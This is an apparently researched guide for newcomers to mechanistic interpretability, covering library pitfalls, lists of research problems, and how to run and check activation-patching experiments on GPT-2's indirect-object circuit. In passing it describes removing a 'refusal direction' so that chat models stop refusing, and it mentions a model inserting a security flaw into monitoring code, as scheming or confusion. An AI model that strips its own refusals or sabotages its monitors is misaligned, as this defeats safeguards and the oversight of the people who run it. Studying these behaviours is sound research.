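TransformerLens calculated the expressions in the two large brackets once and used the results as the new parameters. It also adjusted each layer so that what it added to the residual stream had a mean of zero. This didn't change the model's output, because the next normalisation subtracts the mean anyway.

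The altered model makes the same predictions as the original but has different activations. For example, a layer that originally added (3, 1, 2) to the residual stream now adds (1, −1, 0). This simplifies some analyses, such as measuring how much each component directly raises the score of the right answer. But if a student loads an SAE or a steering vector made from the original activations, the code will run without crashing even though it is applying them to different activations.

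TransformerLens 3.0 leaves the model's parameters unchanged unless the student calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. That is a better default, but students following an older tutorial may get different numbers until they add that call. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the new default is the biggest change in the library's behaviour.

Meyer found that earlier maintainers had renamed some stored activations during the 1.x series, so code written for version 1.0 might fail on 1.17. Version 3.0 renames many hooks again (`hook_resid_pre` is now `hook_in`) but still accepts the old names. Larson says a future version 4.0 may drop them. That version will probably also drop `HookedTransformer`, the loading command in almost every tutorial written before 2026.

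A renamed hook at least produces an error, whereas some outdated nnsight code runs but selects the wrong data. Older examples use `.output[0]` to get a GPT-2 layer's activations, because the layer used to return several things, with the activations first. According to nnsight's current documentation, the layer now returns the activations alone, so the old line selects only the first prompt in the batch. Students can most easily avoid this problem by installing the version a tutorial was written for and not upgrading mid-project. Students who get their code from a language model have the same problem, since the model may have been trained on old examples. NNsight's developers now offer up-to-date instructions for coding agents.

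A library's copy of a model is sometimes inaccurate. Users were urged to upgrade to TransformerLens 2.2.0 immediately because it "greatly improves model accuracy", according to release notes copied by Safety CLI, which implies that people had been studying slightly incorrect copies. Version 2.9.0 brought several more models closer to the originals, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. Wrapping the original code removes most of this risk, but some hooks still depend on the library's own reconstruction of what happens inside a module. While adding the model GLM-4.7-Flash, contributors found that the reconstruction of one type of attention had been ignoring a setting, which put its values off by about 0.005.

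A student can check in a few minutes whether a library reproduces a model's predictions by running one prompt through the library and through plain Transformers and comparing the predicted probabilities. Both need to receive exactly the same tokens. TransformerLens normally puts a start-of-text token before a GPT-2 prompt and Transformers doesn't, and that difference alone changes the activations throughout the model.

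### Who maintains the libraries

All this software is free to students because a few people maintain it. Meyer, a software engineer, took over TransformerLens part-time in April 2024 after Bloom asked him to. In his first month, he and about 20 contributors cleared around 30 proposed changes, many of them long unanswered. Larson, a former colleague whom Meyer had introduced to the project, became the primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. TransformerLens has about 19,000 downloads a week, according to DepScope, though automated systems probably account for many of them. Dumas created nnterp alone and relies on users to contribute missing features.

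nnsight and NDIF have a larger team and a grant from the US National Science Foundation, with further support from Open Philanthropy for several of the researchers. That makes them less dependent on any one person, but more dependent on the grant, since somebody has to keep paying for the GPUs.

None of this is likely to disrupt a 12-hour project, because an installed library keeps working after its maintainer leaves. It matters more to people who teach, because someone has to rerun the tutorial code and correct the names after every major release. If nobody updates a course, its students will lose the setup time that the library was supposed to save.

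## Choosing a question from published lists

Once the model and library are working, the student needs a question, which usually takes a novice the longest to find. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, described research taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems and warned that it is hard to practise.

The main difficulty is that students get little feedback, because they usually have to do most of a project to learn whether it was worth doing. Someone working full-time in two-week sprints can test at most 26 ideas a year. When a project fails, a novice often can't tell whether the idea was bad or they carried it out badly.

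*A Model of Research Skill* recommends seeing as many research ideas succeed or fail as possible. Testing one's own ideas gives the most trustworthy feedback, but it is often slow or expensive. Reading papers is quicker, but researchers mostly publish the ideas that worked.

Nanda suggests that more advanced students spend an hour writing down at least 20 research ideas, rate each out of 10, and compare their ratings with a mentor's. A mentor can rate all 20 in one meeting, while testing them in two-week sprints would take 40 weeks.

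Most beginners don't have a mentor, and Nanda has noticed that they often become confident in a research direction before they can recognise a bad one. A published list lets them rely on the judgement of an experienced researcher, who has already left out the ideas that looked bad when they wrote it.

### Nanda's 200 problems

The best-known list is *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts that Nanda began at the end of 2022, mainly for people new to the field. Other people also spent a fair amount of time on it. Jess Smith helped draft the introduction, and Nanda thanks 18 others for feedback on it.

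Nanda sorted the problems into nine categories: toy language models, circuits in real language models, models trained on algorithmic tasks, superposition (how a model represents more features than it has dimensions), changes during training, techniques and tools, image models, reinforcement learning, and the features that language models learn. Each post explains why he cares about the area and which mistakes to avoid. He also starred the problems he found most exciting, by his own admission "entirely subjectively", and graded them all by difficulty:

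- **A:** a good beginner's problem, which should take a few days to two weeks after learning the basics.
- **B:** approachable for a beginner, but likely to take at least several weeks.
- **C:** harder or vaguer, and possibly a two- to three-month internship project.
- **D:** ambitious, with only a rough idea of what to do.

Even an A problem therefore takes longer than the 12-hour MATS task, and the list doesn't start with the easy ones. The first four problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a web table of the same problems, are all graded B. Nanda called his time estimates very rough guesses, and he made them before coding agents could write most of an experiment. The coding probably takes much less time now, but interpreting the results still takes a while.

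One of Nanda's sample problems is to find out how a one-layer transformer adds five-digit numbers. Researchers had already found that a small model trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, used a method based on Fourier transforms. Nanda wanted to know whether the transformer did ordinary addition in a related way. He thought algorithmic tasks like this were good practice because the right answer is clear, but less useful than studying real language models.

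Another problem concerns backup attention heads. When GPT-2 Small predicts which name should finish a sentence, deleting an important head can cause a later one to compensate, which makes the deleted head look less important than it is. Nanda asked whether models have other backup heads, for example for the heads that continue repeated text. A student could start on this with a free notebook and a few hooks.

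The neuron problems need even less code. Nanda's website Neuroscope shows the texts that most strongly activate each neuron in several language models. He suggested browsing it for a neuron that seems to represent a complex concept, then testing that guess on new inputs.

Jay Bailey turned the list into a spreadsheet so that people could sort the problems by difficulty, see existing work, and leave their contact details if they wanted collaborators. Bailey relied on people to report what they were doing, so the sheet probably missed many who tried a problem and quietly gave up.

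Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 200 problems people took up or solved. The web table's columns for existing and current work would be a place to start such a count. The main evidence that people used the list is the fairly informed opinion of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that such lists had been very useful for people breaking into the field.

*A Retrospective of Richard Ngo's 2022 List* (2026) goes through 26 projects in conceptual alignment research and records which ones people have since done. A similar follow-up for 200 problems would be a bigger job, but it might make a decent first project for someone who likes reading papers.

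Nanda stopped recommending his list in 2024. When Apollo Research published its own project ideas that year, he commented that his were badly out of date. A reader in the comment thread suggested adding a warning, and Nanda agreed, admitting that he had been putting off a new version. In a note dated 19 July 2024, he told readers to treat the list as history. He pointed out, for example, that he hadn't discussed SAEs at all.

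### What replaced it

Apollo's list contains about 45 ideas that its interpretability team came up with while deciding what to work on next. The team warned that some were vague and that not every member endorsed every project. Each idea is labeled with the name of the person who suggested it, and readers could get in touch to discuss one.

A beginner could do much more with some of the ideas than with others. One is to check whether SAEs learn pairs of components that point in opposite directions. A student can download an SAE with 16,000 components and compare all 128 million pairs on a GPU in seconds. Another is to take a mathematical theory of how networks compute with true-or-false values and extend it to real numbers, which has no obvious first experiment.

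*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "problem" more broadly. It shares only its title with the web table and is a review of the field by more than two dozen researchers. Apollo put it together for Schmidt Sciences, a research funder. One of its problems is how to divide a network into meaningful parts, given that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and this could occupy a research group for years. Nanda, a co-author, recommends the review as a quick overview of the field, but warns that opinionated researchers wrote their own sections and often disagreed.

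Nanda's *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* is closer to what a beginner needs, because he wrote it in February 2025 for people about to do his application task. Many of its questions come with a suggested model or dataset. For example, he asks whether a model reaches the same answer if a student keeps the first few lines of its reasoning and has it write the rest again. The student needs only a small reasoning model, some maths problems and a loop. Other questions are much less ready to work on, and Nanda had no idea how to research a few of them, including "Are circuits real?"

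The starter projects in his September 2025 guide are easier still. Several extend published papers, and one is closer to a puzzle. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep a secret word, and the student tries as many methods as possible to find it. Unlike in most research, the student can check whether the answer is right.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a list of research areas to accompany its pragmatic vision for the field. The team wrote mainly for researchers, starting from ways interpretability might reduce the risks of advanced AI and working back to problems. One such problem is how to tell whether a model that inserts a security flaw into monitoring code is scheming or confused. The team also described a model that spends more than 100 sentences on a maths problem, trying a wrong approach, abandoning it and finding a better one.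 The researchers said they didn't know how to give a satisfying account of that computation. A beginner would do better to start with the secret-word models, which the team also mentions.

More recent lists tend to come with a supervisor. SPAR is a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, and its *Research Projects* lists 137 projects for spring 2026, each with at least one mentor, on subjects ranging from interpretability to biosecurity. In one project, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at Berkeley planned to find internal signs of deception in a model and use them to stop the model before it acted. That is an ambitious subject for a newcomer, but the mentors can break it into smaller tasks.

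| List | Written for | Ready for a beginner? |
|---|---|---|
| *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* | People new to the field | The A problems are, but they are old |
| Apollo Research, 2024 | Anyone looking for a research project | A few are |
| Sharkey and colleagues, 2025 | Researchers and funders | No |
| Nanda, February 2025 | MATS applicants | Many are |
| Nanda's guide, September 2025 | People who have just learned the basics | Yes |
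| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Researchers | Few are |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | Applicants to a mentoring programme | Yes, with the mentor's help |

There are now so many lists that choosing one also takes time. LessWrong's *Open Problems* index includes a "List of lists of project ideas in AI Safety", which Veronica Gordi posted in October 2025.

### How to choose

A student can settle on a question in about an hour by trying the options in this order:

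1. **Take a mentor's problem, if there is a mentor.** The mentor probably knows what other people have tried and what a reasonable answer would look like.
2. **Otherwise, extend a paper by one step.** Pick a paper whose model fits on the available GPU, reproduce one result, and then change one thing.
3. **If no paper appeals, take a problem from a recent list.** Read the comments and search for later work before starting. Write down which result would count as a yes and which as a no, and choose another problem if that proves impossible.
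4. **Start, and be willing to switch.** Nanda advises changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and thinks it is fine to change problem after two or three dead ends.

Three dead ends of two hours each would use up half of a 12-hour project, so there is time to change the question once, but probably not twice.

Extending a paper is safer than taking a listed problem because the student has a known result to reproduce first. Nanda's first suggestion is a study by his former fellow Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction in chat models' activations that controls whether they refuse a request. Removing it makes a model much less likely to refuse. The student would reproduce this on a model from the paper, then try it on a newer one with the same prompts. If the newer model keeps refusing, the student can rerun the code on the original model to check whether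 the code is at fault.

Changing the concept instead of the model is also one step, but a bigger one. A student looking for a flattery direction, for example, can't reuse the refusal prompts and has to build a new dataset, which can easily take longer than the experiment. Nanda also tells beginners to avoid papers that are highly technical or need a lot of compute.

Some mentors ask for a small replication before they will suggest a question. Aryaman, a PhD student at Stanford who offers to supervise interpretability projects, asks applicants for a notebook that reproduces one published result, ideally in fewer than 10 blocks of code. They can use GPT-2 and have a language model write the code, and a negative result is acceptable. He is more interested in what they chose to investigate. In return, he offers computing resources and at least one meeting a week. So even a student who wants a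 mentor to suggest a question may have to choose a smaller one first.

### How lists go out of date

Some listed questions get answers almost immediately. In the comments on Apollo Research's list, one reader had already checked an SAE trained on GPT-4 for pairs of components that point in nearly opposite directions, and found that only 286 of about 256,000 components had such a partner. Another reply answered a question about how best to start training an SAE. A student could still repeat the first check on an open model, but would want to read the comment first.

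Others grow into established methods. Nanda's question about rewriting the rest of a model's reasoning was on his list in February 2025. By December, as Google DeepMind's team described, researchers he supervised were using the same idea to measure how much each sentence matters. They have the model finish its reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compare how often it gets the right answer:

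$$\text{importance of } s = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{text up to and including } s) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{text before } s)$$

A beginner who picks up the February question today should probably start from this method and apply it to a new kind of prompt.

Opinions about whole topics also change, and SAEs are the clearest example. Nanda left them out of his list in 2022 and regretted the gap in July 2024. They were popular by then. About half of Apollo's ideas fall under sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. In February 2025 Nanda said he was less excited about them, and in September he described incremental SAE research as a fad that was nearly over. Someone who took up SAEs because of his July 2024 note would have had about 14 months before he advised against the most obvious projects.

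Nanda calls a line of research a fad if it is very popular for a year or so, makes some progress, runs into many limitations, and then loses most of its researchers. Newcomers are especially likely to join a fad late because they are catching up on papers from when it was popular. His guide names three fads, and he worked on all of them.

One of the nine categories in Nanda's own list was interpreting toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition. He thinks researchers have established that such models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubts that more detailed findings will carry over to real language models.

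He also includes finding circuits by patching attention heads and layers. Researchers would identify the components responsible for a task but have no obvious next step, because a single head or layer often doesn't have one clear meaning. Nanda still wants beginners to learn patching, but he thinks a new circuit is no longer interesting enough by itself.

He objects to SAE papers that make small improvements to the method or simply apply it to one more task, though he accepts that calling this work a fad is more controversial. He no longer expects SAEs to transform the field as he once hoped, but he still recommends them as a tool, particularly when a researcher doesn't know what to look for.

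It is hard to say how much published lists contributed to this. Free SAEs and existing tutorials also made certain projects easy, and nobody has measured how many people chose a topic because it was on a list. But a list gives many beginners the same few suggestions. Nanda's applicants have a further reason to follow his suggestions, since he tells them he will be more excited about projects that match his interests.

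*The Field at a Glance* (2026) shows how a newcomer can choose a question from a published list. Its author, who was looking for a direction, relied heavily on Nanda's writing as well as conversations with professors at Yale. The author repeats the Google DeepMind team's list of four ways interpretability could help with safety, then chooses to study whether people can trust the reasoning a model writes down, which the team had also recommended. The author gives sensible reasons for this choice, including that the work becomes less useful if models stop reasoning in English. But the team described research on reasoning models as extremely neglected, and it will become less neglected as more newcomers follow the team's advice.

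Lists also make a field look slightly better than it is. Nanda chose his 200 problems partly because they were concrete and easy to make progress on, and he warned that many important problems were neither. He admitted, when introducing his talk *Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that he felt some pressure to make a messy and uncertain field look tidy and optimistic.

None of this matters much for practice. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about novelty or fads in their first throwaway projects, and he deliberately put his warnings after that stage of the guide. An old question can be better for learning, because the student can do the experiment and then compare the result with published work. Someone who spends four weeks on projects of one to five days each will finish between 4 and 20 of them, and looking for an original idea for every one would waste time.

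The MATS application is an exception, because Nanda hopes to learn something new from it. A student who just wants practice can start on the backup-head question from 2022 right away, but an applicant should first check what people have learned about backup heads since then.

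## Running and checking a first experiment

One of ARENA's tutorials follows a study of how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", because John is giving the drink. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and traced most of the model's performance on it to 26 of its 144 attention heads. As far as they knew, this was the largest attempt at an end-to-end explanation of something a language model does naturally.

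Four years later it is a standard exercise with code to copy, and a student can repeat the first steps in an afternoon. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and partly because its results can be compared with published findings. Easy scoring and published findings are even more useful to a beginner.

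### The prompts and the score

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The second sentence should end in "John". The prompts differ by only one word and have the same number of tokens, so every position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

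The student also needs a number that measures how strongly the model favours one name. The usual choice is the logit difference, which is the score for one name minus the score for the other:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Raising $e$ to the power of the logit difference gives the odds of "Mary" against "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size means odds of about 35 to 1. The right name scored higher than the wrong one on 99.3% of them.

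Those figures compare only the two names. The right name had an average probability of 49%, because the sentence could also continue with a word like "the". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that GPT-2 Small got 79.7% of its prompts right, presumably because the right name had to be more probable than every other token. A student who measures about 80% accuracy probably hasn't made a mistake.

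The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the output of every attention head.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record its logit difference, which should be about −3.5, since "John" is now the right answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, replacing one head's output with the stored one, and record the new logit difference.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other head.

The student reports each result as the share of the logit difference that the patch restored:

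$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the clean prompt gives 3.5, the corrupted one −3.5 and the patched run −1.4, the share is 2.1 / 7, or 30%. Some heads have a negative share because they push the model further towards the wrong name.

*PatchLens* (2026) adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts. Its experiment needs only three forward passes, one for each of the two prompts and one with a patch. Researchers repeat the patched run across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts.

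This pair of prompts also allows two tests of the code. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations before the changed word are identical in both runs, and patching them should restore exactly 0%. Patching the whole residual stream at every position should restore 100%. If either test fails, the hook is in the wrong place.

### How long the experiment takes

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so each pair of prompts takes 144 patched runs, and 100 pairs take 14,400. A prompt is 15 tokens long, including the start-of-text token. At two operations per parameter per token, the total is

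$$2 \times (1.24 \times 10^{8}) \times 15 \times 14{,}400 \approx 5.4 \times 10^{13}$$

operations. The T4 on a free notebook can do about 8 trillion 32-bit operations a second at best. At a quarter of that speed, the whole experiment takes about 27 seconds.

Getting close to that requires running all 100 prompts together, in 144 large runs. If the student runs the prompts one at a time, the program spends most of its time starting each run. At 15 milliseconds each, the 14,400 runs would take just under four minutes, which is still bearable.

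A student who also wants to know where in the sentence each head matters can patch one position at a time. Only the last five positions can have any effect, so this takes five times as long, or a little over two minutes.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with something coarser, such as the residual stream at each layer and position. With 12 layers and five positions, this takes about 11 seconds for 100 pairs. Nearly all the effect should come from the position of the changed name in the early layers and from the final token in later ones. The student can then see roughly which layers move the information between these positions before looking at individual heads.

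These times make Nanda's target of a new plot every few minutes realistic. Each plot takes less than half a minute of GPU time, and the student spends the rest of the time looking at it and deciding what to change. A student who notices an odd attention head can check which words it draws on, try different names, and reverse the direction of the patch within 15 minutes.

The experiment is fast because the model is small and the prompts are short. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so the same experiment takes 5,120 patched runs per pair, each with over 500 times as much arithmetic as a run on the small model. At 100 trillion operations a second, 100 pairs would take about three hours. Faster approximations to patching exist for large models, but a beginner who uses one has to check the approximation too.

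### What Wang and colleagues found

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 Small finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a more precise technique that changes an attention head's effect on one chosen later component without changing its other effects.

Three "name mover" heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, perform the last step by copying a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. Researchers number heads by layer and position within the layer, counting from zero. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues fed each one a name and looked at which tokens its output favoured. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

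Four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 (the S stands for subject) stop the name movers from copying "John". These four use information from earlier heads that detect that "John" has already appeared. The earlier heads and the heads that support them make up nine of the 26.

The simple explanation fits the other ten heads less well. Two of them make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. The remaining eight are backup name movers, which mostly take over when the student removes the ordinary ones.

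To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it, a measure researchers call faithfulness. They left the blocks of neurons alone, so even a perfect score wouldn't have meant they had explained everything.

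A beginner's sweep should pick out some of the same heads, which is a good sign that the code works. A language model's confirmation of the result is much weaker evidence, because the model has probably read about this circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads, but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues, who were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

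### The steering exercise

Nanda's steering exercise is shorter. The student adds a vector to the model's activations to make its text happier. Making the vector from 32 happy and 32 sad prompts takes 64 forward passes, which finish in well under a second if batched together. Nanda advises leaving out each prompt's first token because its activations are often unusually large.

He also warns that the results depend heavily on how strongly the student applies the vector. Testing five strengths with 32 responses each gives 160 short responses to rate. GPT-2 Small can generate them in a few seconds, and a hosted model can rate them for under two cents. The student can then plot happiness against strength.

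If the line rises, adding the vector made the text happier. The student still doesn't know whether GPT-2 uses that direction when it writes happy text on its own. The vector may also represent more than happiness. For example, if the language model that wrote the prompts used more exclamation marks in the happy ones, the vector will probably partly represent exclamation marks too. At high strengths, GPT-2 may just repeat "happy", and a careless rater could give that text the top score.

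The student can check for some of this by adding a random vector of the same length, which shows how much any disturbance changes the ratings. The student can also leave the activations alone and put a cheerful sentence before the prompt. If that works just as well, the vector may still be interesting, but it isn't a better way to make GPT-2 sound happy.

### What the prompts and the score leave out

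A student can use patching or steering to produce a plot in minutes, but the plot looks equally finished whether or not the student's explanation is true. Some possible mistakes are unrelated to the model's internals.

A patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model. On the corrupted prompt the model strongly favours "John", so the damage will lower the score for "John" and appear to restore "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda suggest looking at the two names' scores separately. They trust the logit difference more than other measures, but they recommend calculating several, since that takes almost no extra computation once the model has run.

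A patch can also reveal only what differs between the two prompts. If both sentences call for a name, the heads that work out that a name should come next do the same thing in both runs, and patching them has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt. Applied to the sentence about Mary and John, they give:

| Names, in order | What changes | What patching can help find |
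|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Nothing (clean prompt) | |
| Mary, John, Mary | The right name and its position | Heads that track either one |
| John, Mary, Mary | The right name, but not its position | Heads that track the name itself |
| Mary, John, Alice | No name appears twice | Heads that detect repetition |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the names, with no repetition | As many of the relevant heads as possible |

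A student who uses only the second row can't tell whether a head tracks the name or its position. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads carry both kinds of information, and that position matters more.

Hand-picked examples can mislead. If the right name always comes first, an attention head that favours the first name in any sentence will seem to identify indirect objects. Using both orders equally often lets the experimenter tell the two behaviours apart.

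The direction of the patch also determines what the experiment tests. The steps above copy clean activations into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether a head is enough to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the answer depends on the head.

If the model needs two heads to work together, denoising misses both, because restoring one does nothing while the other is still corrupted. Noising finds them, because corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either head is enough by itself, denoising finds them and noising misses them. Running both directions takes about a minute for 100 pairs, so there is little reason to run only one.

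### Backup heads and unnatural activations

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once. They expected this to ruin the model's performance, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. A student who ran only this test would conclude that the name movers, which write the answer, hardly matter.

The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution. An important head should therefore still show up in a sweep, but its measured effect may be much smaller than its normal contribution.

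Removing or replacing activations can also put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Setting a head's output to zero is the crudest example, because later layers may depend on the head's usual average output. Patching, which copies in the output from a similar prompt, is often preferred partly because it disrupts the model less, but it can still produce such a state.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. They considered patches that replace only one direction within a component's activations, and illustrated the trouble with a tiny network that returns whatever number it receives. It has three internal units, and its output is

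$$y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$$

For an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. The third unit alone determines the output, since the first has no effect on it and the second is always zero.

We can now patch the run with input 1, using the value from the other run but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the other run's output, even though the patch didn't change the unit that normally carries the answer. The patch worked by setting the second unit to 2, a value that no input would produce.

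Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They looked for the signal that controls which position the name movers avoid, and measured how far each patch reduced the logit difference. On their scale, 100% means the two names are tied on average. Patching all the neurons in layer 8 scored −8%, meaning the logit difference rose slightly. Patching a single direction among those neurons, found by optimisation, scored 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that can't affect the output, the score dropped to 13.5%.

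Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argued that an explanation found this way can still help predict and control a model. That is a fair defence if the aim is control, but it doesn't help a student who wants to know what the model does when no one intervenes on it.

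Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method either. They found a direction in the residual stream that passed the same test, with its score falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A beginner who patches whole heads doesn't face this illusion. It becomes a risk when the student searches for directions, especially with a program that selects them by how well the patch works.

### How the method changes the score

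The 87% for Wang and colleagues' circuit depends on both the circuit and how they measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several reasonable ways and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

They varied, for example, whether to replace a head's whole output or only its connections to particular later heads. They also tried replacing activations with those from one other prompt instead of an average over many prompts. The circuit also scored consistently higher on one order of the names than on the other.

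The order of averaging also made a large difference. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

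They also found that scores varied widely between prompts even though the average was good, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. These extremes probably come from prompts on which the full model barely distinguishes the names, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. A beginner should plot the individual prompts before reporting an average.

Miller and colleagues don't think there is always one correct way to replace activations. Using averages from similar sentences keeps the information that a name should come next, while using zeros destroys it. The two methods therefore test circuits for slightly different tasks, and the student has to say which task the circuit is supposed to perform.

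### Several explanations for the same behaviour

A high faithfulness score doesn't rule out other circuits. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative heads, among others. The simpler circuit was better judged by faithfulness alone, since its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46.

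Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because it behaved more like the model when they removed further heads from both. But when they searched for the most damaging heads to remove, the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. Both circuits did about equally badly on that test. They reported this themselves, which is one reason their paper is good to learn from.

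Méloux and colleagues looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and an average of 536 valid ways to interpret each circuit as a combination of simple logical operations.

These numbers don't carry over directly to GPT-2. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, and a language model learns many tasks. But larger networks had more of them, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why it would. A beginner can't settle this in a weekend, but can describe a result as "a circuit" instead of "the circuit".

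Networks can also be described in terms other than circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points to researchers in the 1990s who described small recurrent networks as machines moving between a limited number of states. A circuit description and a state description can both be useful without competing. The XOR network poses a problem because its accounts are of the same kind and contradict each other.

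### Explanations of untrained models

A researcher can catch a misleading method by applying it to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

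The paper gives a similar example using a version of BERT, a language model, with its parameters replaced by random numbers. A probe trained on the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could still tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance, because even a random network preserves some information about which words it received. A student who had tested only the trained model might have concluded that it had learned to represent sentiment.

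Patching-based methods can fail in this way too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used language models with random parameters, which can't do the IOI task. They trained a flexible function to match the models' activations to the steps of an algorithm that solves the task. When they then swapped activations between prompts, the output changed as it would under the algorithm 100% of the time.

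Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible function can match any network to any algorithm. The proof doesn't apply if the function has to be linear, which is one reason to begin with simple tools. The more a method can learn, the harder it is to tell whether the explanation came from the model or the method.

Testing many components produces false positives even when the student doesn't train anything. If a student tests all 144 attention heads and accepts any result that would occur by chance at most 5% of the time, about seven heads will pass even if none of them matters.

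*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't require controls for exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. That seems right for a first sweep. The student needs controls once they make a claim in the write-up about a head from that sweep.

### A checklist for the first project

The following checks fit into a 12-hour project:

1. Set some prompts aside before the first sweep. With 100 pairs, explore on 50 and leave the rest until there is a claim to test. The second half should include new names and sentence templates, with both name orders.

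2. Write down a prediction that could turn out wrong. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 rules out the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should confuse it. They added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of prompts on which the wrong name scored higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra length wasn't to blame. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

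3. Compare the result with a random choice. If the claim concerns five heads, patch 20 random sets of five from the same layers. With 100 pairs, that takes about four seconds on a T4. If the chosen heads beat all 20 sets on the prompts set aside, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. For a probe, shuffle the labels or use an untrained copy of the model. An untrained model is less useful for ordinary patching, because it barely distinguishes the two prompts and the share restored becomes meaningless.

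4. Try the simplest alternative. Nanda says that junior researchers most often go wrong by inventing an elaborate explanation and missing a simple one. For a circuit, remove half the heads and see whether the score changes. For a probe, see whether counting a few obvious words predicts the label equally well.

5. Set a time limit. Three hours is a reasonable amount to reserve for checking, and the GPU will need only a few minutes of it. Most of the time goes on thinking of other ways the same plot could have come about. If the time runs out, list the checks that are missing and claim less. "Patching head 9.9 restores part of the answer on these prompts" is a perfectly good result for a weekend.

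## How much teaching it takes, compared with other first projects

People don't necessarily learn interpretability faster than other kinds of safety research, even though a patching experiment takes seconds to run. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is ARENA, which brings 25 to 30 people to London for five weeks, about three times a year. Participants can spend the first week on the basics of neural networks. They then spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its actions) and evaluations (tests of what models can or will do), and a final week on their own project.

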